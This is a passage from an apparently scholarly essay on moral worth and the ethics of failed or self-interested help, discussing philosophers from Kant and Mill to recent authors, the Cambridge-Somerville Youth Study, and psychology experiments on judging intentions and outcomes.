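- Anna tells a friend a painful truth because she cares about truthfulness, and she has no concern at all for her friend's feelings. On balance she ought to tell the truth, and its being the truth is what makes it right, but she never considered whether the pain might outweigh it.
- Simon helps a friend move house because it is the right thing to do. But he thinks that doing right means benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies.

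On Singh's account, a right act has moral worth if and only if the agent performs it for "sufficient moral reasons as such". Reasons are sufficient if they are strong enough to make the act right. The agent acts on them "as such" if she does so because she takes them to make the act right. Her concern for rightness therefore guides which reasons she acts on, and is not an additional reason.

This handles Anna and Simon well. It is less convincing about a surgeon who treats a stranger's snakebite because he is interested in saving lives but sees nothing morally significant in doing so. Singh gives him no credit, while Arpaly and Markovits could reasonably give him considerable credit. Singh wants to give Huck credit, so he suggests that Huck tacitly recognises Jim's personhood as a moral reason. That is possible, but it attributes to Huck a moral judgement that he explicitly rejects.

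Howard, in *The Goals of Moral Worth*, defends the simpler idea that an act has moral worth if and only if sufficient moral reasons motivate it. He traces the trouble with this idea to the usual assumption that reasons are facts, since the same fact can move people in different ways. The fact that a man is drowning can move both a rescuer who acts from duty and one who acts for pay. Howard draws instead on Donald Davidson, who explained an act by pairing the agent's belief with something she wants. On that approach, the two rescuers have different reasons because they want different things.

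Portmore, in *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters*, thinks most of these accounts focus on the wrong object. He describes two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die unless Slice cuts and Patch stitches that afternoon. If only one operates, he will die in agony, and if neither does, he will die without physical pain. Both doctors want the patient dead, and each knows that the other will not come. Each has also promised to take her husband golfing. Given the other's refusal, each ought to go golfing, and each goes because it is right, but neither deserves any credit for it.

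Portmore argues that it makes no difference if each doctor instead goes golfing because of whatever feature makes it right, such as doing the most good she can in the circumstances, because the doctors still lack concern for their patient. He concludes that an agent earns credit only by responding to what ultimately matters, which may be the people her act affects. He thinks she should care whether her acts are right only because she cares about what ultimately matters.

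This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that the right motive is a wish to do the most good. It has less force against Arpaly and Markovits, who mostly have in mind reasons such as another person's need, and Portmore allows that they may share his view. He also thinks that we can't yet say whether Huck deserves credit, because if Huck would have helped Jim even knowing that Jim planned to murder several children, he did right only by accident. Isserow gives less weight to what people would have done in other circumstances, though her example involves much lower stakes. She thinks that a woman who holds a stranger's baby while he boards a train deserves credit even if she would have refused had she been wearing her Gucci blouse.

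Since 2024, philosophers working in business ethics have also asked when a company deserves moral credit for doing right. It is not obvious how an account based on concern or sympathy would apply to companies.

### The paid rescuer and the dutiful one

The main accounts agree about the paid rescuer but disagree about almost all the other rescuers. The third rescuer in the table dives in because she sees that the man needs help, without thinking of duty.

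| Account | Paid rescuer | Dutiful rescuer | Rescuer moved by the man's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman | No credit | Credit | No credit |
| Arpaly, Markovits | No credit | Credit if his need also moves her | Credit |
| Sliwa | No credit | Credit if she knows the rescue is right | No credit |
| Johnson King | No credit | Credit | No credit |
| Isserow | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Singh | No credit | Credit if she acts on his need as what makes the rescue right | Credit if she at least tacitly sees his need as a moral reason |
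| Portmore | No credit | Credit if her concern for duty comes from a proper concern for people | Credit if she also cares properly about others |

The paid rescuer would deserve some credit if money were not his only motive. Arpaly allows for mixed motives, as with a student who has always wanted to take calculus but was afraid to, and is thankful when it counts toward a degree requirement. She would not have taken it otherwise, but it would be unfair to treat her like a classmate who has no interest in the subject. Similarly, a man who longed to help but needed the promise of money to overcome his fear would deserve some credit for the rescue.

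The dutiful rescuer is harder to judge because "a sense of duty" doesn't specify whether she is also thinking about the man. In most real cases, someone who thinks "I ought to help him" has both him and the obligation in mind. Arpaly, Singh and Isserow would probably all give her credit, and they would disagree only if his danger mattered to her only because it gave her a duty. Isserow would still praise her in that case, as she praises Schmuck. Such a rescuer does seem to deserve some credit, though the man might be uneasy if he knew her motive.

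### Whether a consequentialist can give moral worth a special status

Consequentialists face a difficulty of their own. If an act is right because it does the most good, the right-reasons view seems to give a rescuer credit only when she dives in for that reason. But people who always try to do the most good may well do less of it, as Jack would have at Chartres, so a consequentialist may advise them to have other motives. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should not be guided by it. If consequentialism is self-effacing, the motives people should have would seem to earn them no credit.

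In *Consequentialism and Moral Worth*, Sharadin (2018) discusses critics who conclude that self-effacing consequentialists cannot give a special status to acts done for the right reason. He proposes that consequentialists count as the right reasons whatever motives it would be best for people to have, rather than the reasons that make an act right. If love and a sense of duty are the most useful motives for a rescuer on a riverbank, rescuers who act from them earn credit. He thinks one advantage of this view is that morality would not require anyone to act unworthily.

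This makes moral worth depend on usefulness, with some awkward results. If a town could save the most lives by paying rescuers, and those who thought only of the money entered the water fastest, the hope of reward would be the best motive to have. The paid rescuer would then earn credit, though he earns none under any account in the table.

Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar objection in *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction* (2018). A demon threatens to destroy the world unless you take a pill that will make you as vicious as he is. You ought to take it, and your new desire for innocent people to suffer will be very fortunate, but nobody would call it praiseworthy. Chappell distinguishes fortunate motives, which have good effects, from fitting motives, which are directed towards what is good. Only fitting motives earn credit. He accepts that morality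 could require people to become unworthy, and doesn't consider this a problem, because some things matter more than virtue.

He also thinks consequentialists can keep the right-reasons view if they identify the right reasons properly. "It does the most good" can summarize what makes acts right, while the reason in a particular case is more concrete, such as that this man will live. The rescuer who dives in for his sake then acts for the right reason without thinking about the general good. This solution is better than Sharadin's because, under it, the paid rescuer's motive doesn't earn credit just for being useful.

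Mill's distinction gives moral worth a separate standard but does not necessarily make it valuable in itself. Unless consequentialists agree with Moore that some motives are good in themselves, they can want more creditable acts only for the good that those acts or their motives do.

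## Good intentions that yield no benefit

Most accounts of moral worth apply only to right acts. Whether the failed rescuer acted rightly depends partly on how likely she was to succeed, a detail missing from the story so far.

### An 80% chance and a 1% chance

Suppose two people are drowning and will both die unless someone swims out to them. A rescuer has an 80% chance of saving them both and a 30% chance of dying herself. If each life counts as 1 and staying on the bank as 0, the expected gain from diving in is

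0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 lives.

The sum is the same whether or not the two risks are linked. If they are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Net lives | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both saved, rescuer lives | 0.56 | +2 | 1.12 |
| Both saved, rescuer dies | 0.24 | +1 | 0.24 |
| Nobody saved, rescuer lives | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody saved, rescuer dies | 0.06 | −1 | −0.06 |
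| Total | 1.00 | | 1.30 |

In fact she saves nobody and dies. On the actual-consequence view, which Hájek (2024) calls objective consequentialism in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, she acted wrongly, since one more person would be alive if she had stayed on the bank. On the expected-consequence view, she acted rightly unless she had an even better option, such as throwing a rope.

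Now suppose the current is so strong that anyone who dives in is certain to die, with only a 1% chance of saving the two people first. The expected result is 0.01 × 2 − 1 = −0.98, a loss of nearly one life. Diving in is therefore wrong on the expected-consequence view, even if it saves both people. On the actual-consequence view, it is right if it saves them, because two people live and one dies, and wrong otherwise.

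The expected-consequence verdicts are easier to accept in both cases, but the usual criterion would require the doomed rescuer to die for the two people if she had a 60% chance of saving them, because the expected net gain would be 0.2 lives. Most people would call her sacrifice heroic but not obligatory.

Mill considered a sacrifice wasted if it did not "increase, or tend to increase" happiness. The failed attempt that had an 80% chance of success passes this test if "tend" refers to what was likely or to what such attempts usually achieve, but not if "tend" has Bentham's meaning.

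The 1% attempt did not tend to increase happiness, if that means making an increase likely. Whether attempts of that kind usually increase happiness depends on how we describe the kind. Attempts to save drowning people often succeed, but certainly fatal attempts with a 1% chance of success almost never do. The narrower description is surely the relevant one, because it includes what the rescuer knows. But Mill's "or" has the odd result that if the 1% attempt succeeds, it is not wasted, however foolish it was, because it does increase happiness.

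Someone might defend the 1% attempt by saying that it will inspire other people. That would be another consequence to count, and it would have to be worth about one life to justify the attempt. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill allowed that an ascetic on his pillar may be "an inspiriting proof of what men can do", but denied that he is an example of what they should do. Unlike the ascetic, the rescuer is trying to help someone, but if her example leads more people to jump into hopeless currents, it will make things worse.

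### Jackson's doctor

Moore could say that the rescuer with the 80% chance acted wrongly but was not to blame, and that onlookers who told her to dive in were probably right, as far as they could know. In 1991 Frank Jackson described a case in which this reply does not work. Feldman (2006) retells it with numbers in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. Dr Jill has a patient, John, and three drugs. Drug B will cure him with some uncomfortable side effects. Of the remaining two, one will cure him completely and one will kill him, but she cannot tell which.

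| Option | Possible values | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Drug B | +75 | 75 |
| Drug C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No drug | −50 | −50 |

Either A or C would give the best result, so on the actual-consequence view prescribing B is wrong, and Jill knows it. Yet any sensible doctor would prescribe B. Moore's onlookers could tell the rescuer to dive in because that was probably the right act. But someone who shares Moore's view cannot say that B is probably right, and would have to advise Jill either to do something she knows is wrong or to gamble with John's life.

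*Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes Jackson, who concluded that an act's having the best results cannot by itself guide anyone, because people can be guided only by what they are in some way aware of. Jackson combined a consequentialist ranking of outcomes with the probabilities the agent herself assigns. On his view, a right act does not require a good motive, so Jill still does the right thing if she prescribes B only because she hopes John will remember her in his will.

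A defender of actual consequences can reply that they determine whether an action is right, while expected value is a method for making decisions. Mark Timmons proposed this on behalf of utilitarians, and said that someone who follows the method at least avoids being a "proper object of blame". Feldman thinks that neither this proposal nor Jackson's answers the complaint that ordinary people cannot apply the utilitarian standard. To calculate expected values, Jill would first have to list her options, and Feldman found a website with at least 24,000 drugs, not counting different doses and combinations. Jill would then need the value and probability of every possible outcome of each option. One possible outcome is that John feels so much better after a painkiller that he and his wife conceive a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler.

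Feldman is right that expected values are hard to calculate, and a rescuer on a riverbank has even less time to calculate them than Jill. But Jackson's case doesn't depend on the calculation being easy. Jill can see that B is safe and the other two are gambles without listing 24,000 drugs. Jackson's use of the agent's own probabilities seems more doubtful. If a vain swimmer believes that her 1% chance is really 80%, and that she will probably survive, his account makes it right for her to dive in. It would be better to use the probabilities her evidence supports, though these are harder for her to know.

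### Two ways for a consequentialist to value a failed attempt

Even if the rescuer with the 80% chance did right, three people are dead, and a consequentialist still has to explain what was good about her attempt.

One answer is to look at what people like her usually achieve. Julia Driver argued in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001) that a character trait is a virtue if it systematically produces more good than harm. The rescuer's courage passes this test and Mill's similar one. Mill wrote that even if a noble character does not make its owner happier, "the world in general is immensely a gainer by it".

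On this account, her courage is valuable because it helps people on other occasions, and nothing about the failed attempt itself is good. The value of a trait also depends on circumstances. If currents everywhere became so strong that brave swimmers nearly always drowned without saving anyone, their readiness to dive in would stop being a virtue, although they would care about other people as much as before. Driver accepts that what makes a trait a virtue can lie outside the person's mind. People who admire the rescuer for what she was trying to do will find that hard to accept.

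The other answer is that trying to do good is itself good. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Thomas Hurka developed an idea of Moore's into the general principle that if something is good in itself, loving it for its own sake is also good in itself. People can love a good by desiring it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it. The rescuer pursued the survival of two people, so her attempt had some value even though they drowned.

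Let v be that value, measured in lives. The failed attempt then has a total value of −1 + v. If v is 0.1, the total is −0.9, and the attempt is still wrong on the actual-consequence view. If v is greater than 1, the value of the attempt outweighs the loss of her life, which is very hard to believe. The 1% attempt has an expected value of −0.98 + v, so a large enough v would also justify hopeless sacrifices.

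Hurka avoids most such results by holding that an attitude to something good or evil always matters less than the thing itself. Compassion, for example, is good, but never good enough to outweigh the pain it responds to. This only keeps v below 2, the value of the two lives, so we also need to suppose that v is much smaller. A bystander who longs for the two to survive, but sees that an attempt with a 1% chance of success is hopeless, also has some of this value, so the rescuer gains only the difference in value between pursuing their survival and desiring it.

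Hurka's view accounts better than Driver's for what people admire in the failed rescuer, but it implies that her good will makes up for only a little of the loss. A consequentialist who adopts it must also give up Mill's claim that happiness is the only thing good in itself, and accept that a motive can occasionally determine which act is right.

### Kant on effort and results

Kant thought that a good will, like a jewel, keeps its full worth even when it achieves nothing, so he would not weigh it against lives. But he thought a good will must involve effort, and in the *Metaphysics of Morals* he distinguished choosing from wishing. A person chooses something if she is conscious of being able to bring it about by her action, and otherwise only wishes for it. Someone who dives in to rescue a drowning person, knowing that she has no chance, is therefore not choosing to save anyone. A rescuer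 with a 1% chance can just about choose to save someone, though it might be more accurate to say that she chooses to try.

In the same book Kant gave rules for imputing results, which means treating them as the agent's own doing, to her credit or discredit:

| The act | Good results imputed? | Bad results imputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what duty requires | No | No |
| More than duty requires | Yes | No rule given |
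| Wrong | No rule given | Yes |

He added that nobody is responsible for the results of omitting an act that goes beyond duty. A bystander who declines the 1% attempt is therefore not responsible for the two deaths.

If the rescuer with the 80% chance had a duty to dive in, Kant would impute neither success nor failure to her. If diving in went beyond her duty, he would have credited her with saving the two people had she succeeded. He gives no rule for her failure, but he offers no reason to hold it against her. So two people with equally good wills can be credited with different results. Kant also measures merit by the obstacles a person overcomes, as when someone rescues a complete stranger from great distress at considerable sacrifice. By that measure, a failed attempt can earn as much merit as a successful one.

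Kant applied the rule about wrong acts in his 1797 essay on lying from philanthropy. A murderer comes to the door and asks whether the householder's friend is inside. The householder says no, to protect his friend. But the friend has slipped out unnoticed, and the murderer kills him in the street. Kant held the householder answerable for the death because he lied, however kind his intention. If the householder had told the truth and the murderer had found and killed the friend indoors, Kant would have called the death an accident.

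Hardly anyone accepts this verdict, mainly because hardly anyone thinks the lie was wrong. The rule is more plausible when the wrong is clear. A man who gets drunk to liven up a children's sailing trip and then capsizes the boat is responsible for what happens to the children, even though he only wanted them to have fun. He would also be responsible under Anscombe's rule about the consequences of good and bad actions.

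Kantians might also object to the 1% attempt because people have duties to themselves. Kant wrote in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that the duty to help others has no exact limits, so each person must judge how much she can give up. He argued that a maxim of promoting other people's happiness by sacrificing one's own true needs would conflict with itself as a universal law. This argument gives the rescuer a good reason to refuse the 1% attempt, but it does not clearly forbid the attempt, since she can make one great sacrifice without adopting a general policy of neglecting herself.

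A strict duty to preserve one's life would forbid too much. If it ruled out the attempt with a 1% chance of success because the rescuer is certain to die, it would also rule out an equally fatal attempt with a 99% chance of saving two people. A more sensible objection is that she takes her own life too lightly if she gives it up for such a small chance of saving anyone. But then a Kantian must consider what the sacrifice is likely to achieve, at least when deciding whether it shows enough respect for her own life.

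### Moral luck

The Kantian treatment of the failed rescuer rests on the principle, which many people find obvious, that we can properly judge people only for what they control. The rescuer controlled her effort but not the current. In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers, both called "Moral Luck", arguing that much of our moral life does not fit this principle.

Nagel described a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, and so will everyone else. If no child appears, he is guilty of the same neglect, but people will hardly mention it. Nagel counted four ways in which luck affects such judgements:

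- how a person's actions turn out;
- what situations she faces, since someone who never passes a drowning man never has to show courage;
- what temperament and inclinations she has;
- what earlier causes led to her choices.

Thomas Nagel argued that if we discount everything that depends on luck, the part of a person left to judge shrinks to an "extensionless point". He found no satisfactory solution, because he could not give up either the principle that people should be judged only for what they control or the judgements that conflict with it.

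Williams was more interested in how people look back on their own choices. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art and can justify this to himself only if he succeeds. He also described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which no spectator feels, and people would think less of him if he got over it too easily.

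A rescuer who survived a failed attempt would probably feel agent-regret too. She might go over every stroke for years, although she could have done nothing better, and her friends would be disturbed if she felt only what the onlookers felt. But they would also tell her, sincerely, that she had nothing to reproach herself for. Agent-regret shows that results matter to how people live with what they have done, but it does not show that she deserves less credit.

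Some philosophers, including Norvin Richards in 1986, have replied that results affect our judgements because they are evidence about the agent. Suppose that half of all rescuers are careful and half are careless, and that careful ones succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 40%. If we learn only that a rescue failed, the probability that the rescuer was careless rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

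If the rescue succeeded, the probability falls to about 33%. Someone who thinks worse of a rescuer who failed may therefore be reasoning well, without blaming her for the current.

This explains many judgements in real life, where nobody can see how careful a person was. It cannot justify judging two rescuers differently when we already know that they took the same care and tried equally hard. If people still think less of the one who failed, their feelings are probably mistaken, as Smith said about fortune. The reply also does not address luck in character. Heydari Fard argues that judging people by their desires instead of their results still makes the judgement depend on luck, because outside influences also shape what people want.

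It seems reasonable to treat the two kinds of luck differently, because the rescuer's concern for strangers belongs to her, even if she owes it to a happy childhood, and the current does not. But this means replacing the principle that people are answerable only for what they control with the weaker claim that they are answerable for what their actions express about them.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

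Someone can mean well yet make very little effort to find out whether she is helping. Kant required a good will to use every means in its power, and finding out is often one of them. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he discussed an inquisitor who condemns a heretic to death, sincerely believing that God commands it. Kant said the inquisitor acted without conscience, because he could not be certain of the command and risked doing a terrible wrong. By the same reasoning, careless benevolence is at best an incomplete good will. How much care a good will requires depends on the time available. A rescuer has a few seconds to look for a rope, whereas people who run a charity have years to check whether it works.

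In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard professor of clinical medicine and social ethics, founded a programme to keep boys in Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, from turning to crime. He believed that a steady friendship with an adult would help them, but he wanted to test it. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists sorted 650 boys, aged 5 to 13, into 325 pairs, using 142 characteristics such as health, home life and aggressiveness. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the organisers to cut the study to 253 pairs.

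The programme ran from June 1939 to the end of 1945. Counsellors visited each boy about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The other boys received no special services.

Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, report what researchers found at the first two follow-ups. Neither found a significant effect on crime:

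| Follow-up | Measure | Helped | Not helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 (325 pairs) | Boys who had appeared in court | 96 | 92 |
| 1948 (325 pairs) | Offences charged | 264 | 216 |
| 1956 (253 pairs) | Convicted of a serious crime | 107 | 95 |
| 1956 (253 pairs) | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties, expecting to find benefits that the earlier work had missed. Instead, her *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (1981) reported that 42% of the men who had received help had an undesirable outcome, against 32% of the others. Undesirable outcomes were a conviction for a serious crime, death before the age of 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the web page of the team that now runs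 the research, the men who had received help did no better on any outcome and worse on several. McCord was so surprised that she restarted the analysis from scratch.

McCord first suggested that the programme had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them. She later found evidence that the harm came largely from the summer camps, where boys who were already in trouble could encourage one another's misbehaviour. Welsh (2025) also reports support for this explanation in *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*. But the counsellors chose which boys to send to camp, so those boys may have been heading for trouble anyway.

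There is some reason to doubt that the programme did lasting harm. Welsh and colleagues cite a finding that the boys who received help had started out slightly worse off on 19 of 20 measures, and a suggestion by other criminologists that the harmful effects were rather weak. The 2019 study found no significant difference in deaths. By the end of 2017, 231 of the 253 men who had received help were known to have died, and 215 of the 253 others, but these totals could not differ much because nearly all the men were dead by then. Deaths before 40 are more informative. There were 18 among the men who had received help and 14 among the others. The estimated relative risk was 1.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 2.43, which is too wide to rule out either a large harm or a large benefit. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not prevent crime and may have made some of the boys'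 lives worse.

On the expected-consequence view, Cabot was probably right to start the programme, because in 1939 nobody had evidence that befriending boys could hurt them. On the actual-consequence view, he was wrong if the harm was real and nothing else came of the study. But Welsh and colleagues credit the study with a major influence on later crime-prevention trials, some of which had lasting benefits. If those benefits were large enough, Cabot's programme did more good than harm, though not for the boys he meant to help. That good came from the coin toss and the record-keeping, because without them nobody would have learned anything from the programme, however kind the counsellors were.

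McCord could not have learned from the men that the programme had failed. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, her son and a research assistant recall that most of the men they interviewed remembered their counsellors fondly, and some said they would have gone to prison without them. The men had good reason to be grateful for years of attention from someone who wanted to help, but their gratitude was poor evidence that the help had worked. A counsellor who relied on it would have kept sending boys to the camps.

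## How people judge motives and outcomes: experiments since 2008

Adam Smith claimed from his own observation that people's feelings about merit do not match their principles. Psychologists now test such claims by giving people short stories that differ only in what the agent was thinking or in how things turned out. Most of the stories are about harm rather than help.

### Jenny's welding

In one story from Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. She may or may not want to burn her partner's hand, she may or may not think that the heat will burn it, and the hand may or may not get burned. That makes eight versions, and Cushman wrote eight stories on this pattern. Volunteers on a website read one version of each story and answered a single question about all of them on a seven-point scale, with 160 people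 for each question. The table gives the share of the variation in their ratings that each factor explained:

| Question | Agent expected harm | Agent wanted harm | Harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

When Cushman asked about the act, people almost ignored its result. The result mattered mainly when he asked what the agent deserved, and even then it mattered less than the agent's state of mind. This pattern is nearly the reverse of the popular picture of Mill, in which we judge acts by their results and agents by their states of mind. The exact percentages depend on the stories, and outcomes might have counted for more if someone had died.

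Mill's claim in his footnote that the morality of an action depends on the intention fits people's judgments much better. People thought Jenny's welding was worse when she expected to burn her partner but didn't want to than when she wanted to burn her partner but had no idea that the welding would do it. This result fits Sidgwick's broad definition of intention better than Mill's phrase "what the agent wills to do".

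The effect of desire is harder to reconcile with Mill's distinction. If Jenny expects and wants the burn, burning her partner is part of her plan, so by Mill's reasoning the act itself is different. If she wants it without expecting it, her wish is idle and should count only against her character. Yet desire made people judge the act worse by about the same amount in both cases. They may have counted her motive against the act, although, as Cushman points out, they may also have assumed that someone who wants a harm half expects it.

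Cushman also described a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly certain that the rival has a fatal allergy to them. In one version nothing happens. In the other, the rival dies because the salad already contains hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. The runner does the same thing in both versions and causes no harm in either. Yet 34.5% of people gave the runner no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when the rival lived. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%.

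Cushman argues that a death makes people look for its cause. Some identify the hazelnuts as the cause and never consider the runner's malice. When nobody is hurt, they have only his malice to judge. Smith similarly held that people first resent whatever causes pain. The result comes from a single pair of stories, but it is hard to explain if people judge by simply adding up an agent's intention and the harm he does.

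### Seeing one outcome or both

In Cushman's experiments, each participant read only one ending of any given story. Philosophers who write about moral luck usually present the lucky and unlucky agents side by side. Kneer and Machery tried both methods in *No luck for moral luck* (2019). In their example, Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, and comes back to find him drowned. Beth does the same and finds her son safe where she left him.

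One group of 196 people read about only one of the mothers, and another group of 95 read about both. In the table, d is the difference between the average ratings of Anna and Beth, measured in standard deviations:

| Judgement | d, seeing one mother | d, seeing both | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
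| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Neither difference for permissibility was statistically significant. The pattern was much the same among 320 people who saw both endings of a story about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead. Between 83% and 90% judged the lucky and unlucky toymakers alike on the first three measures, but only 55% did so for punishment.

To find out why a single outcome makes a difference, Kneer and Machery asked another 566 people how likely the accident had been. Those who read about Anna said 59% on average, and those who read about Beth said 47%. The two groups gave similar ratings of whether the mother knew the risk, but those who read about Anna were more inclined to say that she should have known. Nobes and colleagues (2023) used a story about a man who kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. They also found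 that perceived negligence mattered much more than the outcome.

Kneer and Machery attribute the higher estimate to hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was once it has happened. That may be too harsh on people who read only one story, because a bad result can be evidence of carelessness, as Norvin Richards argued, and a drowned child is some evidence that leaving him was dangerous. But people who read both stories can see that the mothers took the same risk, and most of them blame the mothers equally. Smith was therefore too pessimistic about blame, at least if ratings are a fair guide to feelings, though he was closer to the truth about punishment.

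Cushman found that judgements of blame resembled judgements of punishment, while Kneer and Machery found that they resembled judgements of wrongness. This may be because Cushman asked how much "blame" the agent deserved and Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" she was. In their recent review, *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) still conclude that people rely mainly on mental states when judging wrongness. They add that outcomes can affect moral judgements indirectly, by changing what people think was in the agent's mind.

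### Ten societies

Kneer and Machery recruited only people in the United States. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, interviewed 322 people in ten societies about stories in which someone hits a person, poisons a well, takes a bag or breaks a food taboo. Eight of the societies were small traditional communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In some versions of the stories, the person acts on purpose, and in others by accident. Other versions leave out his intention and give him a motive either to do it or to avoid doing it.

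Overall, a deliberate or motivated act had about five times the odds of a rating one point harsher on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji.

This is a problem for Hume's view that people attend to an act only as a sign of its motive, and he might have been describing a custom of his own society. Still, reasons mattered in every society studied. Even on Yasawa, people were much more lenient towards someone who struck another person in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire.

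Giving the man a motive had about the same effect as saying that he acted on purpose. But people may have treated the motive only as evidence of his intention, since someone who hears that a man had a grudge will suspect that the blow was no accident. Bentham would have used the motive in the same way.

Barrett and colleagues asked how bad the act was, how much the man should be punished and what others would think of him. The three answers rose and fell together. But most of the stories gave people little reason to judge the act and the man differently. Taking the wrong bag by mistake, for example, is better than stealing it, and it also reveals nothing bad about the person. The results are therefore only weak evidence that people do not separate acts from agents as Mill did.

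One story is a better test because a well-meaning man does something wrong. He hits someone weak to toughen him up, believing that this is praiseworthy, although his community disagrees. Mill and Ross would both condemn the act but think better of him than of an ordinary bully. In none of the ten societies did people judge him more leniently than someone who simply hit another person on purpose, and his good intentions do not seem to have improved his reputation either. However, the reputation question was about other people's opinion of him, so some of those who expected his neighbours to despise him may have thought better of him themselves.

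### Help that benefits the helper

Mill's paid rescuer does a good thing for a self-interested reason. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, studied a milder case, in which a man volunteers at a woman's workplace only to win her affection. The experiment divided 162 participants into three groups. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, another read that she worked at a coffee shop, and the third read both stories. On a nine-point scale, the first group rated him less moral (4.75) than the second group did (5.62). The third group rated him about equally moral in both stories (5.11 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop), while recognising that his work at the shelter did more good.

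His motive is the same in both stories, so a low opinion of the motive cannot by itself explain the difference. Newman and Cain suggest that charity prompts people to imagine someone doing the same work unselfishly, and he compares badly with that person. Nobody expects unselfishness at a coffee shop. They tested this with a department-store owner who spends millions to improve his company's reputation, either on a donation or on advertising. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the test with 501 people and got an even stronger result:

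| Average rating of the owner (1 to 9) | Donated to a hospital | Bought advertising |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.28 | 6.76 |
| Reminder that he could have done the other | 6.56 | 5.58 |

The difference in the first row is large (0.84 standard deviations), but it reverses once people think about the alternative. This suggests that few of them would defend the first ranking on reflection.

In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) proposes a reason why people make the unflattering comparison. Good deeds normally earn praise and trust, so a person who does one for selfish reasons seems to be claiming a reward he hasn't earned. If so, people should stop marking him down when he is open about his motive. Hafenbrädl repeated the volunteering story with 798 people and again found that the man was rated lower at the shelter (4.63) than at the coffee shop (5.33). But when the man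 told the woman beforehand that he was only there because he wanted to date her, the ratings were almost identical, at 5.07 and 5.09.

Hafenbrädl asked how ethical the man's behaviour was, so defenders of Mill can't easily argue that people were rating only his character. People seem to have rated the act lower because it looked deceptive rather than because it was selfish. Scanlon explained the wrong of false friendship in a similar way. On this account, people should not rate a rescue lower because the rescuer openly expects a reward, since he deceives nobody. They might rate it lower if he thinks only of the money while accepting praise as a hero. Even so, the lowest ratings in these studies are near the middle of the scale, well above what we would expect if people thought the help was wrong.

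The effect can still cost a charity money. In another of Newman and Cain's experiments, 93 people imagined hiring a fundraiser who raised more money than a rival but kept a share as profit. Those who imagined running a charity would give up an average of $173,470 to avoid hiring him, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a corporation. On Mill's view, they should consider what the charity could do with the money.

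### Help that fails

There is much less evidence about people like the failed rescuer. The findings about harm may not apply to her, because praise and blame differ in how sensitive they are to the size of an outcome, as Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020) note in a review of research on moral praise.

Yudkin, Prosser and Crockett report in *Actions Speak Louder Than Outcomes in Judgments of Prosocial Behavior* that people's praise for a good deed depends both on how much it benefits others and on how good it feels to perform. If so, a failed rescue should lose only the part of the praise that depends on the benefit. Barrett and colleagues cite research on failed attempts to help and harm, in which babies as young as eight months responded to what someone was trying to do, not only to the result. This suggests that people begin to notice effort very early, although a baby's preference is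 not a judgement of merit.

Feeling seems to matter too. PsyPost's *Anticipated emotions shape moral praise and character judgments of helpers* describes an experiment in which people gave less praise to unemotional helpers and rated their characters lower. Hume and Schiller would have expected this. It fits less well with the view of Kant, who admired the dutiful kindness of a cold man. But people also thought the unemotional helpers were less morally motivated, so they may have doubted that such helpers cared about doing right, whereas Kant stipulates that his cold man does.

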